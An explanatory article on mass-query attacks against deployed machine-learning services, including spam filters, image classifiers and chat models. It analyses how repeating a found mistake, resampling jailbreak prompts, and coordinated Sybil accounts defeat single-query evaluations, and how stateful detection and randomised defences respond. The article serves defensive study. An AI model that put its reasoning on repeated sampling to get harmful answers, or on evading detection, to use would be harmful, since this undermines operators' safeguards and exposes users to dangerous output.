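# Mass-query attacks on deployed machine-learning services

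## Why repeated queries are a different problem

A mass-query attack is an attempt to exploit a deployed machine-learning system by sending it a large number of inputs, many of them identical or nearly identical. The target may be a spam filter, a classifier that screens uploaded images, or a chat service built on a language model. The inputs may come from one person using hundreds of accounts, or from strangers who copied the same text from a forum, some of whom mean no harm. Researchers usually measure the robustness of such systems on inputs that are unrelated to each other. Those measurements are a poor guide to repeated queries, because repetition changes both what an attacker can achieve and what the operator can notice.

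### Classifiers, chat services and their errors

A deployed classifier turns an input into a score and the score into a decision. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's teaching material on machine learning, uses the example of a spam filter that scores every e-mail from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it is spam. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, e-mails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the e-mail scoring 0.99 does.

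A legitimate e-mail in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam e-mail in the inbox is a false negative. On services with accounts, "false positive" also covers any legitimate input or user that a defence treats as an attack. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Mail operators accept some false negatives because losing an important e-mail is worse than letting a piece of spam through, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out. The error rate is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so it depends on which inputs one counts.

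A chat service has more parts. The language model writes its answer piece by piece and draws each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can bring different answers on different tries. Around the model the operator usually places classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both. These make the same two kinds of error as a spam filter. *Clio* (2024), a paper on the tool with which Anthropic groups conversations on its Claude service by topic, reports that the company's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with a résumé and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31%. (A missed flag does not mean that the model complied, since it may have refused on its own.)

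An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, who coined the term, stresses in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the attacker need not have made it by slightly altering an innocent input. He also stresses that it need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Gilmer and colleagues add that who supplied the input is what matters, and that the input need not be special in any way. On that reading, an ordinary spam message counts if the spammer chose it because the filter misses it.

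Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing beyond what queries return. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. Here, it describes an attacker who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. Mass querying is mostly a black-box activity, because someone with a copy of the model can search for a working input on their own machine and send the service only that input.

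### The independence assumption

Most machine learning assumes that its data are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and in testing, comes from the same source with the same mix of contents. "Independent" means that each input does not depend on the inputs before it. Goodfellow notes that an attacker can break both assumptions. Doctoring a stop sign produces an input from a different distribution, and sending an input the model is known to get wrong at every opportunity violates independence.

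Research has concentrated on the doctored stop sign. The usual benchmark draws an image x with true label y from a test set, looks for the small change δ that does the most damage to the classifier f, and averages the errors:

E[1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)]

where 1(…) counts one for a mistake and zero otherwise. The change is a worst case, or an attempt at one. The image is not. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the result is therefore an average over the data and no guarantee against the worst case, and Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, makes the same complaint: the benchmark picks the starting point at random, when a real attacker can often choose it.

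A filter's average miss rate can hide a lot. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of spam and is fixed, meaning that it always makes the same decision about the same message. Of a million unrelated spam messages, about 1,000 reach inboxes. The standard deviation of that count is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so a count outside 900 to 1,100 would be very unusual.

Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of one message. This is a campaign, meaning many inputs that one actor or a coordinated group sends for one purpose, usually from one template. The filter in effect makes one decision and repeats it a million times, so it has a 0.999 probability of blocking every copy and a 0.001 probability of letting them all through. The average over many such campaigns is still 1,000 delivered messages per campaign, though no single campaign delivers that number. With a thousand campaigns of a thousand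 copies each, the total delivered varies less than with one large campaign but more than with a million unrelated messages.

| A million spam messages, sent as | Average number delivered | Standard deviation | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated messages | 1,000 | about 32 | practically zero |
| 1,000 campaigns of 1,000 copies | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 37% |
| one campaign of 1,000,000 copies | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 99.9% |

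Real campaigns often consist of near-duplicates, inputs that differ from an earlier one only in details that do not change their purpose. A filter may catch some near-duplicates and miss others, but even a weak correlation between its errors makes the total number of errors much more variable. If the errors on any two of n messages have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for a million messages is about 10,000, compared with 32 for independent errors.

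The same applies to legitimate bulk mail. A fixed filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate texts will deliver a newsletter to all of its million subscribers or to none, because every copy has the same text.

The average of 1,000 also depends on the spammer picking the text blindly. In a test set attack, the spammer tries ordinary messages until one gets through, then sends that one in bulk, which avoids the 0.999 chance of total failure. The filter's error rate on unrelated spam remains 0.1%, and a fresh test on unrelated spam would confirm it.

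When a chat model samples its answers, every copy of a prompt has the same probability of producing a bad answer, but the outcome can vary from copy to copy. Someone who sends the prompt a million times therefore has a million chances of getting a bad answer.

### Four patterns of repetition

In the simplest form of repetition, the attacker takes one input that the system is known to get wrong and sends it many times. This suits an attacker who benefits from volume, such as a spammer or someone spreading a fake photograph, but it works only if the system keeps making the same mistake. Exact copies are also the easiest for an operator to recognise, so the attacker has a reason to vary them.

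When a service's answers to the same query vary, an attacker can repeat the query until a favourable answer turns up. The attacker doesn't need to know of a mistake beforehand, as long as each try has some chance of producing one. Goodfellow notes that getting a steady supply of errors from a randomised classifier takes more work, since an input that succeeded once may fail the next time and the attacker has to keep a running estimate of how often each input works. A spammer needs most copies delivered, but one success is enough for many purposes, such as getting dangerous instructions from a chat model.

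An attacker who does not yet know an input that the model gets wrong may search for one by sending many similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes this search on image classifiers. The attacker repeatedly makes a small change to an image and checks the answer, moving towards an image that the classifier gets wrong but that still looks like the original. When the service returns only a label, the attacker must try many nearby images to learn which direction is promising, so the queries are unusually similar. The repetition is a by-product of the search, and the attacker may send the input that causes harm only once.

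One text may also come from many separate people, some of them innocent. Goodfellow gives the example of a legitimate e-mail sent to two recipients, who each ask the same server whether it is spam. On a chat service, the text might be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. One person copies it from a forum to use it, and another pastes it in to ask what it does. The traffic can resemble a coordinated campaign even when there is none. Goodfellow considers a simple rule against repetition, in which a classifier declines to judge any input it has seen before, but concedes that it could decline a significant share of honest queries where many users send the same one.

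### What a threat model must specify

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. For repeated queries, it has to start with the goal, because repetition helps with some goals more than others. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong answer, from an untargeted one, which succeeds with any wrong answer. They also ask whether the attacker can choose the starting point. A spammer who only needs to deliver some advertisement can discard every draft that the filter catches. Someone who wants to post a compromising picture of one particular person can crop or recolour it but cannot swap it for another.

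Gilmer and colleagues also assume that a successful attack is one that causes a labelling error, which is too narrow for chat services. In distillation, someone trains one model on the outputs of another, so good answers are the most useful to the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. The prompt is harmless by itself, but variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a dangerous task into small, innocent-looking questions. In both cases, a test that scores one query at a time may find no error, because the harm comes from the queries taken together.

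A limit of twenty queries per account restricts an attacker much less if they have Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one actor presents as separate users. Some attacks also need few queries to find an input that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and sent them to a model that its designers had hardened against small pixel changes. The median number of queries before the first mistake was six. An attacker using this method could find a mistake well within most query limits and need many queries only to exploit it.

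The information in each answer matters as much as the number of answers. With a score, the attacker can see whether the last change helped even when the decision stayed the same, while a label alone is informative only when it changes. Chen and colleagues regard the label-only case as the most realistic for deployed classifiers. A mail user, for example, sees only which folder a message landed in. A chat service returns whole paragraphs, and that text may itself be what the attacker wants.

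Goodfellow uses two cases to show why the consequences of a failed attempt matter. In one, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition at a guarded door. Every failed attempt risks arrest, so the intruder gets few tries, and a low average error rate is a real deterrent. In the other, someone uses anonymous accounts to upload candidate fake images to a service that detects fakes. Failed uploads carry no penalty, so even a detector that is right 99% of the time may be of little use. The attacker needs only one image that passes, and passing makes that image more credible. The deterrent at the door is also much weaker if the intruder can buy the same face-recognition product and practise at home.

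Losing an account is less serious for an attacker than arrest but worse than no penalty. Chen and colleagues assume that each new account requires something, such as a valid phone number or a credit card, and that the operator closes an account on detecting an attack. They count how many times an attacker is detected before succeeding. This seems more useful than a plain success rate, at least where new accounts really do have such requirements.

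### What the operator can see

A test on single inputs also leaves out the operator's main advantage, a view of all users' traffic at once. Chen and colleagues note that earlier defences assumed a classifier must judge each input by its content alone. They propose stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. Their system keeps a separate history for each account and looks for queries that are too similar to one another. If the attacker prepares the input offline on a substitute model and sends it once, there are no similar queries for the system to find.

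Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single account's history would show. Using the tool described in *Clio*, Anthropic found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together, and removed them. Because the tool groups conversations by meaning, it linked several attempts whose wording would have evaded simple text matching.

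This view also has gaps. The tool detects only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. A group of similar conversations can also include some from people who have done nothing wrong, so Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically just because their conversations fall into such a group.

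## Finding one mistake and repeating it

Researchers measure a classifier's error rate on a test set, which consists of ordinary labelled examples kept out of training. In the test set attack, the attacker submits the same kind of examples, unaltered and one at a time, until the classifier gets one wrong, and then submits only that example from then on.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the search and use it to check published defences. Every defence they surveyed fails this check because each has some reported errors on ordinary data. The idea of repeating the mistake comes from Goodfellow, a co-author of their paper, who had described it in his lecture a month earlier. In his 2019 article, he works out what the search and the repetition achieve together.

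Finding a mistake takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted of mistakes by Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some users had made an effort, for example by putting a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone.

### The error rate under attack

Let r be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of inputs that the attacker can send in total. If the probes are independent draws, the first mistake comes on probe n with probability (1 − r)^(n−1) × r, and the average value of n is 1/r. The attacker therefore spends about 1/r inputs on the search, and each of the remaining m − 1/r causes an error. The error rate under attack, which Goodfellow writes as r̃, is

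r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, whose test set has 10,000 pictures. A classifier with r = 0.02 makes its first mistake after 50 probes on average. The other 9,950 inputs are copies of that mistake, which gives an error rate of 99.5%. He reports 99.51% because he also counts the first mistake. The same classifier would make about 200 errors on 10,000 unrelated pictures.

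For a spam filter with r = 0.001 and a campaign of a million messages, the search takes 1,000 messages on average and r̃ is 99.9%. About 999,000 messages reach inboxes, compared with an average of 1,000 for a spammer who picks the text blindly. Bad luck makes little difference, because the spammer has a 99% chance of finding a mistake within about 4,600 messages, less than half a percent of the campaign.

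Goodfellow also asks how accurate the CIFAR-10 classifier would have to be to hold r̃ to 5%. Solving the formula gives 1/r = 9,500, so r must be roughly 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 pictures instead of one in 50.

Even that is too optimistic. The formula subtracts the average length of a search, as if every search ended in time. This does no harm when m is much larger than 1/r, but at r = 0.0001 the average search is as long as the whole attack. Some attackers find a mistake early and others never find one. To average over both, note that input number j causes an error only if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)^j. Averaging this over all m inputs gives

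r̃ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

At r = 0.0001 and m = 10,000, r̃ is about 37%, whereas the short formula gives zero. Keeping r̃ to 5% requires an r of about 0.00001. At that rate, roughly nine in ten attacks find no mistake, and the rest find one about halfway through, on average.

The longer formula gives these results for a campaign of a million messages:

| Filter's miss rate on unrelated spam | Average length of a full search | Average share of the campaign delivered | Chance that none gets through |
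|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5% | 90% |

Moving from the first row to the second removes nine tenths of the unrelated spam that reaches inboxes, but less than one percent of this attacker's spam.

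### When the attack is feasible

The calculation assumes a fixed model, which will make the same mistake tomorrow as today. A success may not repeat if the model's answers vary, and the attacker may have to search again if the operator changes the model during the campaign.

The attacker also has to see which probe succeeded. A spammer can do this by opening a mailbox with the provider and checking where each draft lands. The mistake must also be worth repeating. Getting a photograph of a traffic cone classified as a hot dog is of little use to an attacker, and a spam message too garbled to read sells nothing even if it gets through the filter. So r should be the rate of useful mistakes, which may be well below the error rate on a benchmark.

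The remaining assumption is that an attacker can probe the system repeatedly with little effort or risk. This holds for Goodfellow's fake-image detector but not for his guarded door. Suppose that the right patterned glasses would get one person in a hundred past the face recognition at the door. An intruder who searches for that person on the spot has a 99% chance of failing on the first attempt, and an arrest would rule out a second. So m is effectively 1, the longer formula gives r̃ = r, and the usual benchmark measures about the right thing.

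The fake-image detector has the same 1% error rate, so an attacker needs 100 uploads on average to find a mistake, and with anonymous accounts a failed upload has almost no consequences. Goodfellow adds that someone who wants to damage a political cause can often choose from many fakes that would each do the damage.

An attacker who searches offline on a copy of the model needs only computing time for the 1/r probes, and the first live input succeeds. Intruders at the door therefore no longer risk arrest while searching, but they still need someone on their side whom some pair of glasses would reliably get through. The system's error rate is now the share of people for whom such a pair exists. If that share is one in 10,000 and a group has 50 candidates, the chance that at least one will do is about 0.5%. Goodfellow counts this as a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

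The copy does not have to be exact. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers queried a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute on its answers. They then used the substitute to create altered digits, 84.24% of which fooled the hosted classifier. An attacker may not even need to query the target. Goodfellow's lecture reproduces an experiment in which images built to fool four image classifiers at once also fooled a fifth, which was not used to build them, at least 94% of the time.

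### Why robustness to small changes does not help

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered. A certified defence goes further and proves that no change below a certain size to a given input will alter the model's decision. Both defences concern small changes to a typical input. The test set attacker chooses the inputs, discards those the model handles correctly, and does not need to alter the one it gets wrong.

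Adversarial training often shortens the search for a mistake, because it tends to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) reports that it lowered an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 99.72% to 97.17% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error rate rose tenfold, so the average search fell from about 357 probes to about 35. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 83.63% to 75.37%, which shortens the search from six probes to four. Adversarial training did improve accuracy on MNIST against an attack that searches through many small alterations of one image, from 29% to 59%.

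A certificate can even help the attacker. It guarantees that the decision stays the same within a certain distance of an input, whether or not that decision is right. If the model misclassifies a picture and the certificate covers it, every altered copy within that distance will get the same wrong answer. The attacker can then vary the copies to make them harder to match, knowing that all of them will work.

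### When only one wrong answer will do

Useful mistakes are rarer for a targeted attacker. Goodfellow suggests dividing r by the number of classes k as a rough correction. For the CIFAR-10 classifier this gives 0.02/10 = 0.002, so the average search grows from 50 probes to 500 and the error rate under attack falls from 99.5% to 95%. With 1,000 classes and the same r, the search would take 50,000 probes on average. A speech recogniser can output so many different sentences that blind search for a chosen one is hopeless.

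Dividing by k treats all wrong answers as equally likely, which they usually are not. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, attacked a classifier of house numbers and found that a 5 turned into a 2 more often than into a 1 or a 7. An attacker will therefore find a common confusion sooner than the rule predicts and a rare one later. The correction doesn't apply to the spam example, because a spammer wants only one kind of error, spam that passes as legitimate mail, and the filter's miss rate already measures that.

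### Fewer mistakes or a changing model

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a higher error rate on ordinary inputs as a loss of security. They reason that a classifier that errs on more of the inputs available to an attacker can only be easier to attack. They advise designers to reduce errors on expected traffic and to shrink the total volume of possible inputs that the model gets wrong.

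Goodfellow disagrees in a subsection of the same paper. He thinks security depends on whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them, and that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. He cites a simple attack that computes one altered version of each picture. These altered versions have zero volume in the space of all possible pictures, yet most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong. Consistent with this, Gilmer and colleagues found that on an artificial dataset, a powerful attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below one in a hundred million. Random probing would need more than a hundred million tries on average to find one, but a low error rate is little protection against an attacker with a better search method.

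Goodfellow (2019) uses this to argue against fixed models in general. For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 1 as m grows, so a better classifier only delays this. He also doubts that r can become small enough, because some inputs are ambiguous and he thinks the lowest error rate any classifier could reach is well above 0.0001 for many tasks. He writes that a fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point, and concludes that models will have to keep changing while they are in use.

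The point about ambiguity is weaker than the point about large m, because an input that no classifier could label reliably may also be unclear to people. A spammer gains little by repeating an advertisement that readers cannot understand. The point about large m follows from arithmetic, but it describes a limit, and m is finite in any real campaign.

Suppose each probe costs the attacker c and each delivered copy is worth v. The search costs c/r on average and the campaign brings in about mv, so the attack is profitable only if mv is greater than c/r. If a delivered copy is worth a hundredth of a cent, a million copies bring in $100. At one cent per probe, finding a message that gets through costs the spammer $10 on average if the filter misses one in 1,000, so the attack is profitable. If the filter misses only one in 100,000, the search costs $1,000 and the attack loses money. The operator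 could also raise the search cost to $1,000 by keeping the first filter and making each probe cost a dollar. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) includes a similar condition in its model of the attacker: the campaign must be much larger than the exploration before it to justify the expense.

A hard limit on attempts also supports the argument of Gilmer and colleagues. They note that a social media site might ban a user on the first attempt to upload a pornographic image. An attacker with 20 accounts then has 20 tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is 33% at an error rate r of 0.02, and 2% at r = 0.001. With so few tries, a lower error rate reduces the attacker's chances almost in proportion. Lowering r therefore helps a lot when the attacker can make far fewer than 1/r probes, and very little when the attacker can make far more.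 Goodfellow seems to accept part of this, since he recommends limiting queries alongside a changing model.

Galloway and colleagues object to Gilmer and colleagues from another side. The designer of a system knows its accuracy in advance, can tell users about it, and can improve it by collecting more data. A somewhat higher error rate therefore need not make the system less secure, whereas adversarial examples expose behaviour that the designer never measured. This is a reasonable answer for a system that meets ordinary inputs in their ordinary proportions. It doesn't meet the test set attack, because knowing that a model errs on 10% of inputs does not tell the operator which one will arrive a million times. (Galloway and colleagues do add that a model without high enough accuracy has no place in a security-sensitive application.)

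In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked systems that classify software as harmless or malicious. They used features of harmless programs to alter malware until the detector classified it as harmless. For most of the defences, this took fewer than 100 to 150 queries on average, depending on the dataset. They then measured how often a successful file still evaded detection over 100 attempts.

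One of the fixed defences combined several models and raised an alarm if any one of them did. On one collection of Android malware, the attack got past it with only about 20% of the files, while several other defences gave almost no protection. This supports Gilmer and colleagues, since a detector with fewer mistakes to find held up better against a limited search. But every file that got through kept working in all 100 attempts, as Goodfellow would predict. The defence's low miss rate also came with far more false alarms on legitimate software than most of the other defences raised.

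The same experiments included four defences meant to change during use. Three were no better than a fixed model on this measure, and successful files worked 100% of the time. Against the fourth, files the attackers had prepared on substitute models worked between 53% and 95% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Even the lowest of these rates would be enough for a spammer. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) proposes a model that updates on every input, so that an attacker never faces the same defence twice.

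Amich and colleagues tested whether replacing a service's models stops an attacker from reusing mistakes. Their system answers from a pool of models and swaps in a new pool after a set number of queries. They collected inputs that had fooled the first pool and sent them to the next four. On handwritten digits, about 87% of these inputs no longer worked. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only about 21% stopped working, so an attacker could still have reused most of them.

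## Asking again when the answers vary

The test set attack works best when a mistake repeats reliably. If a system's answers are partly random, an attacker who needs only one success, such as one set of dangerous instructions, may benefit from repeating a failed query. A spammer, who needs most copies of a message to get through, may do worse against such a system.

### One success or many

Let p be the probability that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

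1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds independently with a small probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the average number of successes. With p at one in a million and a million tries, np is 1 and the chance is about 63%. It is below 100% because some runs of a million tries produce two or more successes and others produce none. The attacker would need about three million tries for a 95% chance.

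On average, a fraction p of tries succeed, however long the attacker continues. In the example, a million tries bring an average of one success. That may be enough for someone who wants a set of instructions, but not for a spammer, who needs to deliver many e-mails.

Reducing p helps the operator a lot when np is small. At a million tries, cutting p from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%. Cutting p from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 makes almost no difference, because the attacker is nearly certain to succeed either way.

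### Classifiers that answer at random

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the attacker's gain from repetition the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking after their parents have refused. The attacker they study submits the same image repeatedly, sees only the label, and wants at least one wrong label.

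Researchers tested randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of every CIFAR-10 test image through the underlying classifier. They shuffled each image's results into groups and took the most common label in each as one answer from the defended system. Groups of 100, the size the defence's inventors used, gave 1,000 answers per image, enough to estimate how often the system gets that image wrong.

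For comparison, they built a version that resets its random-number generator to the same seed before every query, so each image always gets the same noise. This version is either always right or always wrong about a given image.

Lucas and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the system labelled it correctly on every try. By this measure, the randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, while the fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed level. The randomised version did worse at every group size they tested.

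If the randomised version labels an image correctly with probability c, it is right N times in a row with probability c^N. The fixed-seed version draws once and keeps the result, so its chance of being right every time is c, however many times the attacker asks. Averaged over images, c^N cannot exceed c. Lucas and colleagues state this inequality for each image separately, which is too strong. For example, if the randomised version gets an image right 90% of the time, it has an 81% chance of getting it right twice in a row. But if the fixed seed produces a wrong label for that image, the fixed-seed version gets it wrong every time.

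That unlucky image is exactly what a spammer looks for. Suppose three spam filters each miss 1% of spam on average:

| Filter | Chance that a given message gets through at least once in 100 tries | Share of a campaign delivered with the best message |
|---|---|---|
| Always misses 1 message in 100 | 1% | 100% |
| Misses every message 1% of the time | 63% | 1% |
| Misses 1 message in 50 half the time, and no others | 2% | 50% |

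The middle column describes an attacker who must send one particular message. An attacker who can send 100 different messages has about a 63% chance of at least one success against any of the three filters, because each new message has a 1% chance of getting through. So randomness hurts the operator mainly when the attacker needs only one success and has few other messages to try. It helps against a spammer, but only to the extent that no single message gets through often.

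Goodfellow argues that a real random classifier will have some inputs for which the most likely answer is wrong. The correct answer to such an input is less likely than the wrong one, so its probability is below one half, and the classifier errs on more than half of the copies. A spammer who finds just one of these inputs can expect more than 500,000 deliveries from a million messages, so the randomness cuts the damage by less than half compared with a fixed filter.

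The spammer has to estimate each message's success rate and decide whether to use one that gets through 55% of the time or keep looking for a better one. But sending 100 test copies of a message is enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points, and 100 copies are a tiny part of a campaign of a million.

Goodfellow's bound is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. If that answer is the most likely of k possible answers, its probability is at least 1/k, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for a classifier with 1,000 classes. For a spam filter with two possible answers, the bound is again one half.

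Some randomised defences are worse for the operator than a fixed filter. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that deliberately gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. A spammer who sent a million copies of any message could deliver about 200,000 of them without searching for a version that evades the filter, and the filter would also block a fifth of legitimate mail. The paper also surveys better designs, such as choosing at random from a varied set of trained classifiers, which an earlier study found reduced accuracy only slightly.

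Yang and Chen (2018) argue in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* that random choices make a spam filter harder to evade. Their example filter has three small decision trees that check features such as the share of dollar signs in an e-mail. A spammer can fool one tree by changing one feature, and a majority vote of all three by changing two. If the filter instead picks two trees at random and accepts a message only when both accept it, the spammer needs three changes to get past some of the pairs.

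This measures how much the spammer must edit a message but doesn't account for sending it repeatedly. The message with two changes gets past one of the three possible pairs. If the filter drew a pair uniformly at random for each copy, a third of the copies would arrive. A spammer who needed only one delivery would have a 70% chance of getting it within three tries.

### Where randomness does protect

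Randomness can also make it harder to construct a bad input. Lucas and colleagues tested this on DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image, then cleans it with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, before classification. Their attacker knew the model and computed small changes to CIFAR-10 images to cause errors. With one fixed noise pattern, the defence classified 67% of the images correctly. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using fresh noise on every query raised it to 88%.

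Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, which is not random. This seems right, but the remaining 21 percentage points are a large loss for an operator who fixes the noise completely. The two-pattern result suggests a compromise. Two patterns recovered 16 of the 21 points, and three did as well as fresh noise. A system that cycles through three patterns can give a repeated image at most three different answers, so a fourth try gains the attacker nothing. (These figures come from a single kind of attack, and a stronger one might lower them all.)

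With randomised smoothing, fixing the seed made no measurable difference to this kind of attacker once the system used at least five noisy copies per answer. However, a fixed seed voids the defence's mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows it, because the guarantee assumes that the noise is a fresh random sample, and an attacker who knows the noise can design an image against it. The operator therefore has a reason to keep the seed secret, even though knowing it did not help the attacker in the experiment.

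### Sampled answers from a chat model

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports sending each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, at the default setting of Ollama, a program for running language models. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests.

Three automated scoring methods put the share at 50%, 80% and 100%. Some automated scorers count any answer without the usual words of refusal as a success, even if it is incoherent. Repetition makes such errors much more important, because the formula for repeated tries applies to the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's. If a scoring program wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 harmless answers.

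In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a prompt as successful only if a language model acting as judge gives the same verdict ten times in a row. This rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they switched off the randomness in the judge, so they attribute it to the judge rather than the chat model. Requiring every verdict to agree matches the goal of an attacker who wants reliable results, while counting any success matches the goal of one who needs a single answer. The two rules could give very different success rates for the same prompts, so results are hard to compare when a study does not state which rule it uses.

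The 42% figure is also a poor guide to what would happen after 1,000 tries, because that depends on how p varies among the requests. If all 50 had the same probability of success, it would be about 0.5% per try, and 1,000 tries would raise the share to over 99%. If 21 requests were easy and the other 29 impossible, the share would stay at 42%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this variation. They used existing data from repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 harmful requests, the latter sent to several commercial models and Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each single problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them followed a different law in most cases:

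−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once the average success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. This share shrinks as a power of k, which is much slower than exponential decline.

The slow decline comes from a few requests with very small values of p. Easy requests succeed early, so the average p among the remaining requests keeps falling. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times in a row is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after 100. By comparison, a request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row.

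Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if the distribution of p follows a power law near zero. Results from Llama 3 8B support this explanation. Every request to it succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers contribute to the pattern by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty. The constants in the law would then depend on the selection of requests as well as on the model, and traffic on a real service could follow a different curve.

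### Forecasting from a smaller test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of p to predict results that would be expensive to measure. They make 100 attempts at each harmful request and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities. If S(n) is the share of requests with at least one success in n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

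S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have probabilities close to zero, so additional attempts bring successes slowly. If S(100) is 60% and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts and 94% after 10,000.

In their abstract, Feng and colleagues report an average error of 1.66 percentage points when predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25.) They also found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A risk ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong for an attacker who keeps trying. Their model treats the prompt, the answer and the judge's verdict as one random draw, so an accurate forecast predicts the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

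This kind of forecast covers repeated attempts at a fixed set of requests. An operator also needs to know what will happen when a service receives far more requests than its developers tested. The service then generates more answers and is more likely to receive an unusually dangerous query.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that one answer to a query shows a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one answer, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

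1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This becomes the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability of producing the behaviour.

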